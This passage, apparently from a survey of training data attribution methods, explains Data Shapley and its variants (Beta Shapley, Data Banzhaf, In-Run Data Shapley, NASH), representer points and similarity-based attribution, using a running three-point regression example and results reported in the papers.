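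Leave-one-out is also a semivalue, so it satisfies symmetry, linearity and the null-player condition. It fails only efficiency, since its scores in the regression sum to 0 instead of 1. This weakens an early argument for using Shapley values on data. In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) said that those three conditions alone determine the Shapley value up to a constant, and that leave-one-out violates them. Anyone who prefers Shapley values for their fairness therefore has to defend efficiency, or rely on how well the scores work in practice.

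### Data Shapley

Exact Shapley values require a model for each of the 2ⁿ subsets. The method of Ghorbani and Zou, Data Shapley, estimates them with an algorithm called truncated Monte Carlo:

1. Put the training examples in a random order.
2. Train a model on the first example, then on the first two, and so on. Credit each new example with the change in performance.
3. Stop once performance is within a set tolerance of the full model's, and give the remaining examples zero for this order.
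4. Repeat with new orders, and average each example's credits until they settle.

The tolerance is based on how much the measured performance varies across resamples of the test set. Without truncation, one order of 1,000 examples takes 1,000 training runs. For models trained by gradient descent, a faster version called G-Shapley takes one gradient step per example and records the change in performance after each, so one order takes a single pass through the data.

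On synthetic datasets of 4 to 14 points, small enough to compute exact Shapley values, the truncated estimates had correlations of 0.984 to 0.995 with the exact values. On larger synthetic datasets, values computed by training on only the first quarter of each order had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with those from complete orders. G-Shapley agreed well with the truncated method for logistic regression on synthetic data, but less well on sets of photographs in which some were mislabeled, where the correlations were 0.57 for flowers and 0.62 for clothing.

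Ghorbani and Zou tested whether low values reveal wrong labels. They changed 600 of 3,000 labels in a spam dataset and 100 of 1,000 in each of the two photograph datasets, then checked examples from the lowest value upwards. Data Shapley found the errors with the fewest checks on all three datasets. Leave-one-out worked reasonably well for logistic regression on the flower photographs, but was close to random for the spam filter and the small neural network that classified clothing.

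They also valued 1,000 patients in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, for predicting breast and skin cancer. Removing the highest-valued patients made the model's predictions worse, and removing the lowest-valued ones improved them. To choose new patients, they trained a second model to predict a patient's value from their features and diagnosis. Adding the patients with the highest predicted values improved accuracy more than adding random ones.

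In another test, they trained a classifier of skin lesions on 1,155 photographs from an image search and valued each photograph by how much it improved the classifier's performance on expert-labelled images. Dropping the photographs with negative values and giving more weight to the valuable ones raised accuracy from 29.6% to 37.8% on other expert-labelled images. This method is useful when good data is scarce, but there must be enough good data to measure the values.

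### The choice of utility

An example's Shapley value depends on the model, the performance measure and the rest of the training data. Ghorbani and Zou computed values for 22 UK Biobank health centres on ten cancer prediction tasks, using three kinds of model. The average rank correlation was 0.52 between logistic regression and random forests, 0.42 between random forests and nearest neighbours, and 0.32 between logistic regression and nearest neighbours. On one task, the last pair had a correlation of −0.17. If the centres were paid by value, their payments would therefore depend partly on someone else's choice of model.

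A low value doesn't always mean bad data either. The Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. Ghorbani and Zou suggest that its patients differed from the general population. Age was the best predictor overall, but in Nottingham the patients with and without a diagnosis had similar ages.

### Noise in the rankings

Random differences between training runs can overwhelm the values. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) computed values for CIFAR-10 images five times, changing only the random seeds used to train the network. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for Shapley values. For any k up to 50, fewer than 10% of the places in the top or bottom k% of the ranking went to the same images in all five runs. Among the 20 images they plotted, the values of the five mislabelled ones largely overlapped with those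 of the other 15.

Averaging each subset's performance over several training runs would reduce this noise but would multiply an already large amount of computation. The alternative is to change how much weight each subset gets.

Kwon and Zou found that marginal contributions to large subsets carry the least information. As a subset grows, adding an example changes performance less, so the change is harder to distinguish from random variation. In their classification tests with 200 examples, 10% of them mislabelled, correctly labelled and mislabelled examples were hard to tell apart by their marginal contributions to subsets of more than 150. The Shapley value still weights all subset sizes equally.

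### Beta Shapley and Data Banzhaf

One procedure describes all the main alternatives. It draws a number t between 0 and 1, includes each of the other examples with probability t, and measures the marginal contribution of example i to the resulting subset. The score is the average over many repetitions. If every value of t is equally likely, the score is the Shapley value, and if t is always 1, it is the leave-one-out score.

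Beta Shapley, the method of Kwon and Zou, draws t with a probability density proportional to

t^(β−1) (1 − t)^(α−1).

Setting α = β = 1 gives Data Shapley. Raising α shifts weight to small subsets, and raising β shifts it to large ones.

Data Banzhaf always uses t = 1/2. It gives every subset equal weight, so for the three points it matches the least-squares datamodel:

φᵢ = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

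Most subsets contain about half the examples, so those sizes dominate. With 1,000 examples, almost all subsets have between 450 and 550. For the three points, the weights and scores are:

| Method | Weight on no other points | Weight on one other | Weight on both others | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Data Shapley | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.93 | −0.27 | 0.33 |
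| Data Banzhaf | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.85 | −0.35 | 0.25 |
| Beta Shapley, α = 4, β = 1 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 1.51 | −0.17 | 0.67 |

Only the Data Shapley scores add up to 1. The Banzhaf scores add up to 0.75 and the Beta Shapley scores to 2, so both need rescaling before they can be used to divide a payment.

Wang and Jia chose the Banzhaf value because, as they prove, it has the largest "safety margin" of any semivalue. The safety margin is the smallest error in the measured performances that could reverse the order of two examples, provided that the true performances clearly separate them at every subset size. This guarantee covers the worst case over all patterns of error, so the Banzhaf value may not be the best method for the noise in a particular training procedure.

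The Banzhaf value is also easier to estimate, because every trained model contributes to every example's score. One trains models on random subsets of the data. An example's score is then the average performance of the models trained with it minus the average performance of those trained without it.

Kwon and Zou favour small subsets because they analyse the variation that comes from which other examples happen to be in the data, whereas Wang and Jia favour medium ones because they consider errors in the measured performance. Each pair reports that its method beats Data Shapley at finding bad labels. Neither method is meant to predict the effect of deleting an example from the full dataset.

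### Exact values for nearest neighbours

Shapley values can be computed faster for some models. In 2019 Ruoxi Jia and colleagues showed how to compute them exactly for K-nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a query by a vote among the K closest training examples.

Sort the n training examples by distance from the query. Let rᵢ be 1 if the i-th closest has the query's correct label and 0 if not, and let the utility be the number of correct votes divided by K. If n is at least K, the values are

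φₙ = rₙ/n and φᵢ = φᵢ₊₁ + ((rᵢ − rᵢ₊₁)/K) · min(K, i)/i.

The recursion works because replacing one example with the next one in the sorted list changes the vote only if exactly one of them has the correct label and fewer than K closer examples are present. Averaged over all orders of arrival, the probability of the second condition is min(K, i)/i.

Suppose K = 1 and three examples, ordered from nearest to farthest, have right, wrong and right labels. The farthest gets 1/3, the middle one 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, and the nearest −1/6 + 1 = 5/6. These sum to 1, the score for a correct prediction. Leave-one-out would give the nearest example 1 and the others 0, missing both the harm the wrong label could do and the farthest example's value as a backup.

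For each query, the calculation takes one sort and one pass through the list, without evaluating any subsets. To apply it to a neural network, researchers run the nearest-neighbour classifier on the network's representations and use the resulting values as a stand-in for the network's own. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) object in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* that it is unclear how closely such a stand-in matches the original training, or how to interpret its scores.

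### In-Run Data Shapley

Their own method, In-Run Data Shapley, redefines the game so that nobody has to retrain anything. At each training step, the players are the examples in the current batch. The utility of a subset S is the change in the loss on a query if the step had used only the gradients of S:

v_t(S) = ℓ(q, θ_t − η_t Σ ∇ℓ(z, θ_t)) − ℓ(q, θ_t),

where q is the query, η_t is the learning rate and the inner sum covers the examples z in S. By linearity, an example's Shapley value for the whole run is the sum of its values for the separate steps.

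Since each step is small, a first-order approximation gives

v_t(S) ≈ −η_t Σ ∇ℓ(q, θ_t)ᵀ∇ℓ(z, θ_t).

Each example now adds the same amount whatever else is in S, so its Shapley value is that amount, −η_t∇ℓ(q, θ_t)ᵀ∇ℓ(z, θ_t). Summing this over the training run gives the full version of TracIn.

A second-order version adds

(η_t²/2) ∇ℓ(z, θ_t)ᵀ H_q Σ ∇ℓ(z′, θ_t),

where H_q is the Hessian of the query's loss and the sum covers every example z′ in the batch. This divides the interaction between each pair of examples equally between them. If a batch contains several near-copies, the term usually reduces the credit that each receives. Copies in different batches don't interact in the formula, though a later copy may get less credit because the model has already learned from an earlier one.

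In the three-point regression, the single step from slope 0 to slope 1 lowers the loss on C from 2 to 0. With that loss as the query, the first-order scores of A, B and C are −1.33, 0 and −2.67, which sum to −4, twice the actual change. The second-order scores are −0.67, 0 and −1.33, which sum to the actual change of −2. In real training, the steps are much smaller relative to the curvature. On GPT-2, Wang and colleagues found that the error in the estimated loss change was generally less than 10% with first-order scores and less than 4% with second-order scores.

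If the query is the slope itself, the in-run scores are 1/3, 0 and 2/3, the same as TracIn's, and differ widely from the retraining-based Shapley values. Both sets add up to 1 and satisfy all four axioms. The axioms determine how to divide the credit for a given utility, but not which utility to choose. In-run scores, like TracIn's, are based on the actual training run, so they don't estimate how the model would have turned out without an example.

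To compute the scores quickly, Wang and colleagues split an example's gradient for a layer into input activations a and output gradients s, as K-FAC does. For inputs that aren't sequences, the inner product of two such gradients is (a₁ᵀa₂)(s₁ᵀs₂), which can be computed without constructing either gradient. With the query added to the training batch, one backward pass provides everything needed. On one A100, first-order scoring took barely longer than ordinary training, and second-order scoring took about twice as long. Both were more than 30 times faster than computing each example's gradient separately.

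They used the method on the smallest GPT-2 model, trained on the Pile, a large collection of text, with its copyrighted parts removed. In one test, they had GPT-4 write texts that resembled a Wikipedia passage about a band to different degrees, then ranked about 320,000 training passages by their effect on each text. For texts that shared only the passage's general topic, such as a story about a violinist, the Wikipedia passage's average rank was about 142 with second-order scores, 292 with influence functions and 20,917 with BM25.

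Wang and colleagues conclude that some data owners deserve royalties even when a model's output doesn't resemble their work. But a passage can rank high among 320,000 and still account for a very small share of the total, and they didn't test how the model would perform without it. Their result is therefore compatible with attribution decay, since a passage can help during training even if other passages would have replaced it.

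The scores also changed during training, which methods that use only the final model can't show. For a mathematical query, general web text helped in the first few steps, then briefly hurt, and finally had almost no effect, while scientific papers from arXiv contributed far more than their share of the data.

The strongest evidence comes from retraining. About 16% of the passages in a sample of 10 billion tokens had second-order scores indicating that they made the model worse on the Pile's validation data. Some were low-quality text, while others may have only differed from the validation data. A new model trained without any of these passages reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer steps than without filtering, slightly better than after filtering with influence functions.

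Researchers have to choose the queries before training starts, or save checkpoints and approximate the scores later. The fast calculation also assumes plain SGD. Wang and colleagues use it as an approximation for Adam and report that this works in practice, but Deng and colleagues' tests of similar formulas suggest that ignoring the optimiser can make individual scores much less accurate.

### The dispute over choosing data

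An obvious use of Shapley values is to keep the examples with the highest values and drop the rest. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, showed that this can be no better than choosing at random. (Jiachen Wang also led the work on Data Banzhaf and In-Run Data Shapley.)

They prove that if the utility can be any function, no rule based only on the Shapley values can guarantee a better result than guessing which of two subsets would train the better model. This is because n values can't preserve the utilities of 2ⁿ subsets, so very different utilities can produce the same values.

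They illustrate this with three clients who contribute data and a test set drawn equally from three sources. In one case, each client has data from a different source, so any two together reach an accuracy of 2/3. In the other, clients 1 and 2 both have data from the first two sources, and client 3 has data from the third. Clients 1 and 2 together still reach only 2/3, but clients 1 and 3 reach 1. In both cases, all three clients have a Shapley value of 1/3. The values split the credit between redundant clients correctly, but don't show which clients are redundant with each other. Leave-one-out and Banzhaf values have the same limitation.

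Real utilities are not arbitrary, and Wang and colleagues also identify cases where choosing the highest values is optimal. One is a mixture of good and bad data in which replacing a bad example with a good one never makes the model worse. The top values then pick out the good examples, provided that one selects exactly as many as there are. Another is any utility of the form

v(S) = g(w₀ + Σ wᵢ),

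where the sum covers the examples in S and g is an increasing function. Here the top values give the best subset of every size.

Experiments with logistic regression were consistent with this account. On clean datasets, the subsets with the highest Shapley values performed slightly better or worse than the average random subset, and clearly worse than the best of 50,000 random subsets. When many of the labels were wrong, the subsets with the highest Shapley values matched or beat the best random one. Data Shapley's success at finding wrong labels is therefore poor evidence that it can choose among good examples.

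Two years later, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) replied in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* that the values are useful but that people combine them badly. Validation accuracy is measured over many different examples, and a single score per training example doesn't show which of these it helps the model get right. Selecting data by adding up scores can therefore pick many training examples that all help with the same easy cases.

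Their method, NASH, computes a separate Shapley value φᵢ(q) for each training example i and validation example q. This takes almost no extra time, because each trained model has to classify every validation example anyway. NASH then looks for the subset M of a given size that maximises

Σ_q −exp(−λ Σ φᵢ(q)),

where the inner sum covers the examples in M and λ is a setting that the analyst chooses. Once M provides plenty of support for one validation example, more support for it adds little, so the method turns to others. It builds M greedily, adding whichever example raises the objective most. Selecting 10,000 of 20,000 examples for 5,000 validation examples took about 53 seconds once the values were available.

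The case with redundant data shows why this helps. Clients 1 and 2 each get half the credit for the first two sources, and client 3 gets all the credit for the third. Choosing clients 1 and 2 gives totals of 1, 1 and 0 for the three sources, while choosing clients 1 and 3 gives 1/2, 1/2 and 1. Both pairs of clients add up to 2, so ordinary Data Shapley scores them equally, but the NASH objective ranks clients 1 and 3 higher for any positive λ.

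The theoretical argument for NASH assumes that a training example either never hurts or never helps the prediction on a given validation example. Tian and colleagues found few violations of this in their data. In their main experiments, which ranged from logistic regression to fine-tuning Llama-2-7B, NASH achieved higher validation accuracy than random selection, Data Shapley and the other methods tested at every subset size. It also improved selection with Banzhaf and Beta Shapley values, and still outperformed Data Shapley when they added wrong labels.

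These results don't contradict the theorem, because it applies to a single value per training example and NASH uses a value for every pair of training and validation examples. In Tian and colleagues' tests, choosing the training examples with the highest ordinary Shapley values was sometimes worse than choosing at random.

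## Representer points: writing a prediction as a sum over training examples

Representer points divide a network's output for one query among its training examples. Each example gets one term, and the terms add up exactly to the network's output after a small adjustment to its last layer. The method requires only the trained network and this adjustment. Shapley values instead divide the model's performance among the examples, and computing them usually requires training on many subsets of the data.

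### The representer theorem

Suppose a linear model predicts wᵀa(x), where a(x) is a vector of features of the input x, and training minimises the loss plus a penalty on the squared length of w. Any part of w that is perpendicular to the features of every training example has no effect on the training predictions. It can't lower the loss, but it does add to the penalty, so the best w has no such part and must be a weighted sum of the training examples' feature vectors. The prediction for any input x is therefore

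Σ αᵢ a(xᵢ)ᵀa(x),

a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples. The representer theorem extends this to kernels, which are similarity functions that equal an inner product of features.

A deep network learns its features, so the theorem doesn't apply to the whole network. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, treat the earlier layers as fixed and apply the idea to the last layer. Let a(x) be the activations entering that layer and W its weights, so that the output is o(x) = Wa(x). A classifier then uses the softmax function to turn these outputs into probabilities. If training minimises the average loss plus λ‖W‖², the derivation takes three steps:

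1. At a stationary point the gradient with respect to W is zero. For example i this gradient is sᵢaᵢᵀ, where aᵢ is the example's activations and sᵢ is the derivative of its loss with respect to the outputs. So (1/n) Σ sᵢaᵢᵀ + 2λW = 0.
2. Solving for W gives W = Σ αᵢaᵢᵀ, with αᵢ = −sᵢ/(2λn).
3. Multiplying by the query's activations gives o(x) = Σ αᵢ aᵢᵀa(x).

The training loss doesn't have to be convex, and the stationary point doesn't have to be the best minimum.

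Each αᵢ has one entry per class. With cross-entropy loss, the entry for a class is (1 − p)/(2λn) if the example has that label and −p/(2λn) if it doesn't, where p is the probability the network assigns to that class for the example. An example therefore gets a large term only if the network fits it imperfectly and its activations resemble the query's. A last-layer influence function gives the same terms if its Hessian includes the curvature of the penalty but not of the loss.

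### An exact sum is not a forecast

Adding the penalty ½λθ² to the total loss in the three-point regression, with λ = 2, gives a fitted slope of θ = 6/(6 + λ) = 0.75. For the query x = 1, the term for a training point (x, y) is (y − θx)x/λ, which is 0.625 for A, −0.375 for B and 0.5 for C. These terms add up to the model's prediction, 0.75.

But removing A lowers the prediction by only 0.179, from 0.75 to 0.571. The other coefficients depend on the fitted slope, so they change too. B's term goes from −0.375 to −0.286 and C's from 0.5 to 0.857, which makes up for most of A's missing 0.625. Although A has the largest term, removing C changes the prediction most, by 0.25.

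The terms also depend heavily on λ:

| λ | Prediction | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.23 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.625 | −0.375 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 5.16 | −4.84 | 0.65 |
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 50.17 | −49.83 | 0.66 |

As λ approaches 0, the line misses A and B by about 1 each, so dividing by λ makes their terms grow without bound in opposite directions. C's error shrinks with λ, and its term approaches 2/3. The leave-one-out effects approach +0.2, −0.2 and 0. The largest term is C's when λ is above 3 and A's when λ is below 3.

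The formula for αᵢ gives only one of many sums that equal the prediction exactly. A and B have the same x, so adding 1 to A's coefficient and subtracting 1 from B's would leave every prediction unchanged. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, show that the coefficients are not unique whenever the matrix of similarities between training examples has no inverse. If similarity is the inner product of activations, this is always the case when there are more examples than activations.

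### Refitting the last layer

Most networks don't meet the condition in the first step. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* notes that the last layer has rarely reached a stationary point when training ends, and that the estimates are likely to be poor without further fitting. For a new network, Yeh and colleagues suggest including the penalty in training and finishing with a more precise optimiser. For an existing network, they suggest keeping the earlier layers and refitting the last one, with the penalty, to reproduce the original network's probabilities.

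They tried the second remedy on a VGG-16 image classifier with CIFAR-10 and λ = 0.001. It took less than a minute, and the correlation between the original and refitted probabilities was almost 1 on both training and test images.

The sum is then exact for the refitted network but only approximate for the original. Refitting also changes what the coefficients mean, because it uses the original network's probabilities as targets instead of the labels. An example's coefficient reflects how far the penalty has moved the refitted network's prediction from the original's on that example. Two images with the same activations get the same coefficient even if one has the wrong label.

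### The original experiments

The clearest advantage over influence functions was speed. On CIFAR-10, refitting took about 7 seconds, and scoring every training image for a query then took 0.1 seconds, compared with 267 seconds for influence functions. On Animals with Attributes, a set of animal photographs, refitting took 12 seconds and scoring took 0.19 seconds, compared with 173 seconds for influence functions. Each representer score needs only one inner product, whereas influence functions at the time needed a separate inverse-Hessian calculation for every query. EK-FAC has since narrowed the gap.

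To test whether the coefficients reveal wrong labels, Yeh and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell cars from horses in CIFAR-10 after flipping 40% of the labels. They checked examples in order of coefficient size, corrected the wrong labels and retrained. This method found about as many errors as influence functions did and gave higher test accuracy. However, accuracy after retraining is an uncertain measure. A NIPS reviewer of *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018) pointed out that in the submitted draft, influence functions found more wrong labels than random checks at one stage, yet retraining after the random checks gave higher accuracy.

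Yeh and colleagues also looked at the training examples with the largest positive and negative terms, which they call excitatory and inhibitory. For a photograph of a rhino, the positive examples were other rhinos and the negative ones included similar-looking elephants and zebras, while influence functions gave no useful examples. The positive and negative examples come from different classes partly because of the formula. An example's coefficient for a class is usually positive only if the network assigns the example to that class. The similarity can't reverse that sign, because the last activations of the ResNet-50 they used are never negative.

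In their most interesting case, the network misclassified 15 of 181 test photographs of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among the most inhibitory. These images showed antelopes alongside other animals but had labels such as "zebra" or "elephant". Yeh and colleagues concluded that the network had learned from these labels to suppress "antelope" when a larger animal was also present. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by correcting the labels and retraining.

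The reviewers found the method more convincing as a debugging tool than as an explanation of single predictions. One objected that the explanation came from the person looking at the negative images. Another suggested removing the top-ranked examples and retraining until the prediction changed, a kind of test that later papers adopted.

Yeh and colleagues also reported that every influence score was exactly zero for more than 30% of CIFAR-10 test images. Their comparison with representer points is partly a comparison of different quantities, because representer points explain the network's output and they measured influence on the query's loss. That loss is almost flat when the network is confident. Influence functions can also explain outputs, but Pruthi and colleagues note that it is unclear how representer points could explain a loss.

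### The same examples for a whole class

Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021), in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, applied the method to a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and found that the results depended on λ. For the same test image, the top three training images with λ = 0.00001 were all different from the top three with λ = 0.0001. An analyst can't tell from the scores which list to believe, and both lists describe refitted networks instead of the original.

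The other problem was that different queries returned the same training examples. Four test images from the same predicted class had the same top three training images in the same order. In a test on film reviews, two positive reviews also had an identical top three. The ranking depended mostly on αᵢaᵢ, which is the same for every query. The last layer's activations tend to be similar within a class, so changing the query hardly changes the order.

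This makes the antelope result harder to interpret. If the method often gives the same list for a whole class, the four images may also have ranked highly for antelopes that the network classified correctly.

### What the last layer misses

A training example can also affect a prediction by changing the earlier layers, but representer points treat those layers as fixed. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar tested how much this matters. They place representer points in a family of methods that score each training example by multiplying a coefficient for that example by its similarity to the query. Influence functions belong to the same family, and their similarity term includes the inverse Hessian.

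They trained small convolutional networks, removed the examples with the most negative scores for a query, up to a tenth of the training data, and retrained. If the scores are right, the query's prediction score should rise. The table gives the average rise for three versions and for random removal. "Training history" means the coefficient adds up the example's loss derivatives over the whole run, and "all layers" means the similarity compares the gradients of the output with respect to every parameter.

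| Coefficient | Similarity | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Toxic comments | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refitted network (representer points) | Last layer | 2.51 | 1.65 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Training history | Last layer | 3.44 | 2.26 | 1.34 | 2.14 |
| Training history | All layers | 3.52 | 3.26 | 2.08 | 2.56 |
| Random removal | – | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Representer points beat random removal on images, but on toxic comments the difference was within the margin of error. Including the earlier layers helped most on CIFAR-10, while changing the coefficients made a bigger difference on the other three datasets. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the loss derivatives carry less information once training has converged, which is also why early checkpoints are useful for TracIn.

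### Local Jacobian expansion

Sui, Wu and Sanner avoid the penalty altogether. They start from the trained last layer W, take one small step that raises the loss, and call the new weights W*. A first-order expansion of the gradient shows that a single Newton step from W* leads back to approximately W. This step is a sum over training examples, so the original network's output is also a sum. Apart from the error of the approximation, example i's term is

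(1/n) [W*a(x) − the change in the output along H⁻¹∇ℓ(zᵢ, W*)],

where H is the Hessian for the last layer at W*.

The first part is the same for every training example, and the second is nearly a last-layer influence score. In the three-point regression without a penalty, a very small step gives terms close to 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3. These values are the influence scores, +1/6, −1/6 and 0, plus a third of the prediction each. B therefore gets a positive term even though it lowers the prediction. Yeh and colleagues also noted the close resemblance to influence functions in their 2022 paper on TracIn.

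The new version fixed both problems in Sui and colleagues' examples. Queries from the same class had different top images, and the top three for one image stayed the same when the step size varied by a factor of 20. In the label-checking test on CIFAR-10, it found about 60 more wrong labels than the original method after checking 40% of the data, an improvement of 3%. On film reviews the gain was about 1%. The method still ignores the earlier layers and must invert a Hessian, though only for one layer.

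### Models with other penalties

The representer formula relies on a squared penalty, but many models with more features than examples use an L1 penalty, λ Σ |θⱼ|, which sets most parameters to exactly zero. Tsai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models*, derived a version for this case. For a linear model, the term for training example i is

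−(ℓᵢ′/(nλ)) Σ |θⱼ| xᵢⱼxⱼ,

where ℓᵢ′ is the derivative of the example's loss with respect to its prediction, and the sum runs over the features j. Features that the model ignores drop out of the similarity.

They tested it on logistic regressions for three datasets by removing the 1% to 5% of training examples that most supported a prediction and retraining. On newsgroup posts with 1.36 million features, the prediction score fell by an average of 3.73, compared with 2.58 for influence functions and 2.47 for the ordinary representer formula. The new version also did best on the other two datasets, and it was 25 to 44 times as fast as influence functions. So representer terms can identify groups of examples that matter, even though the size of a term doesn't predict the effect of removing an example. However, these were linear models, which have no earlier layers for the method to miss.

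A version of representer points for recommender systems can write a user's predicted rating of a film as a sum over other users' ratings of the same film, or as a sum over the same user's ratings of other films. Both sums are exact for a model trained with the matching penalty, even though they use entirely different data. Tsai and colleagues rank the terms from both sums together. On Amazon video-game reviews, removing the 3 to 15 most supportive ratings lowered a prediction by 0.184 on average, compared with 0.123 when the ratings were selected using an approximation to influence functions and 0.070 when they were selected at random.

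Other variants replace part of the model with a component that fits the theorem better. *TREX* (2020) extends the idea to ensembles of decision trees by fitting a kernel model to features taken from the trees' structure. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) refits a network's last layer as a support vector machine. Training examples that lie safely on the correct side of the decision boundary then have terms of exactly zero, which leaves fewer examples to inspect.

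*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) still lists representer points among the main gradient-based methods, alongside influence functions, TracIn and TRAK.

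## Similarity of representations and text

Representer points multiply each training example's coefficient by its similarity to the query. Similarity methods use only the similarity. If φ(z) and φ(q) are the representations of the training example and the query, the score is their inner product φ(z)ᵀφ(q), or their cosine similarity, which divides the inner product by the product of the vectors' lengths. These methods need no gradients or retraining. One runs every training example through a network once, stores the vectors and looks up the nearest ones for each query. Deng and colleagues classify similarity methods under "Others" in their survey, but on some tests these methods outperform ones that need far more computation.

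In the three-point regression, the representation is x. The inner products with the query x = 1 are 1 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, so C ranks first even though its leave-one-out effect is zero. Cosine similarity gives all three points the same score, while distance ranks A and B ahead of C. A raises the prediction by 0.2 and B lowers it by 0.2, but all three measures score them equally because they differ only in y, which the representation leaves out.

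### What to compare

A language model produces a vector for every token at every layer, so an analyst must choose a layer and then either take the last token's vector or average the vectors across the text. The last token's vector in the final layer is a common choice because the model uses it to predict the next token. The analyst can also use a separate embedding model trained for text search, but the similarity scores then don't depend on the model being explained.

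Word overlap takes this to its limit and uses no network at all. The usual BM25 score of a document d adds up, over the words w in the query,

idf(w) · c(k + 1) / (c + k(1 − b + b|d|/m)).

Here c is how often w occurs in d, |d| is the document's length, and m is the average document length. The factor idf(w) is larger for rare words. The parameter k limits how much a repeated word can add to the score, and b controls the penalty on long documents.

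These choices change what counts as similar. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) fine-tuned language models on several kinds of instructions and compared the nearest neighbours that different methods returned. BM25 often matched texts that shared a prompt template, while hidden states, embeddings and gradients more often matched texts with a similar task structure or kind of response. These three methods could place refusals of unsafe requests beside statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date, though the two share little except that neither solves a task.

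### When resemblance misleads

All these methods assume that the training examples most similar to the query also influenced the model's answer. This assumption often holds, but it can fail in several ways.

Examples that look alike can have opposite effects on a model, as A and B do. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for language models, includes a realistic case in which the task is to find unsafe examples in a fine-tuning set that also contains safe refusals of toxic prompts. The refusals resemble the unsafe examples but teach the model the opposite behaviour.

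Similarity scores also don't account for redundancy, because each score depends only on the two examples being compared. If the training set contained a thousand near-copies of the query, each would get almost the maximum score, even though the others provide nearly the same information.

Harmful examples can also be very unlike the query. Suppose the three-point regression gains a fourth point, (10, 0). Measured by distance, this point is by far the least similar to the query, yet it lowers the slope from 1 to 0.06. The inner product ranks it first but gives it a positive score, even though the point lowers the prediction.

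Training data similar to an output can help users understand a problem even if it didn't cause it. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built the language model Steerling-8B, whose users can retrieve such data and then correct the model's behaviour by adjusting concepts inside it.

### Sanity tests for similarity

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, proposed three minimum requirements for an explanation of the form "the model says cat because it saw this similar cat":

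- **Model randomisation.** The ranking of training examples should change when a network with random parameters replaces the trained one.
- **Identical class.** The top-ranked training example should have the class that the model predicts for the query.
- **Identical subclass.** After the original classes have been randomly merged into two and a model trained on those, the top example should still come from the query's original class.

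They ran the tests on two image, two text and two tabular datasets, using logistic regression and neural networks. The table gives average success rates for some of the 14 measures.

| Measure | Depends on the model | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, cosine | no | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Last hidden layer, cosine | yes | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Last hidden layer, inner product | no | 0.579 | 0.284 |
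| All hidden layers, cosine | no | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Influence functions | yes | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| RelatIF | yes | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Gradients, inner product | yes | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Gradients, cosine | yes | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Measures based on hidden layers could fail the randomisation test because, on some datasets, their rankings had a correlation above 0.7 with those from a random network.

Cosine similarity of gradients did best partly because, like RelatIF, it ignores gradient length. When Hanawa and colleagues used inner products, the same few images with large gradients ranked highest for queries from many classes. But RelatIF did clearly worse than gradient cosine, so ignoring length explains only part of the result.

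The other advantage is that a gradient contains the label. In logistic regression, the cosine of two gradients equals

cos(r, r′) · cos(x, x′),

where r is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the correct answer, which has a 1 for the right class and 0 elsewhere. Two examples with the same label never have a negative cos(r, r′). With only two classes, it is exactly +1 for the same label and −1 for different ones, which is the distinction that plain similarity misses between A and B.

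The class test therefore favors measures that use the label. It also tests whether an explanation looks plausible to a user, so an influence function can fail it by correctly assigning a large effect to an outlier from another class. The results support using gradient cosine to choose illustrative examples, but they don't show that it predicts the effect of removing training examples better than influence functions.

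### Tracing facts with word overlap

BM25 became the main baseline after Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) found, in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, that it outperformed methods with access to the model. They fine-tuned the language model mT5 on Wikipedia sentences stating known facts. For facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, they tested whether each method could find the sentences that stated them.

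BM25 had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.776. Hidden-state similarity reached 0.643 and TracIn 0.486, or 0.624 when TracIn used checkpoints from pretraining instead of fine-tuning. To save computation, each method ranked only a few hundred candidates, which always included the right sentences and BM25's top 100. Searching the full dataset could only have lowered the scores of TracIn and hidden-state similarity, so BM25 would still have ranked first.

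The hidden states worked best when taken from the embedding layer, before the network has combined the words, so even their success seems to come largely from shared vocabulary. The test suited word matching because the queries and sentences often used the same names for things. Gradients were also at a disadvantage because of what Akyürek and colleagues call saturation. The model may have nearly learned some of the facts before fine-tuning, which has an effect like that of the low-loss penalty.

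They removed both problems by using invented facts about numbered entities and writing each entity's name in four ways, so that the wording often differed. TracIn then scored 1.000, hidden states 0.996 and BM25 0.877. The first two figures are upper limits because of the candidate lists. BM25's original win was therefore largely due to wording. Chang and colleagues later found that the passages stating a fact are often not the ones that most affect the model's answer.

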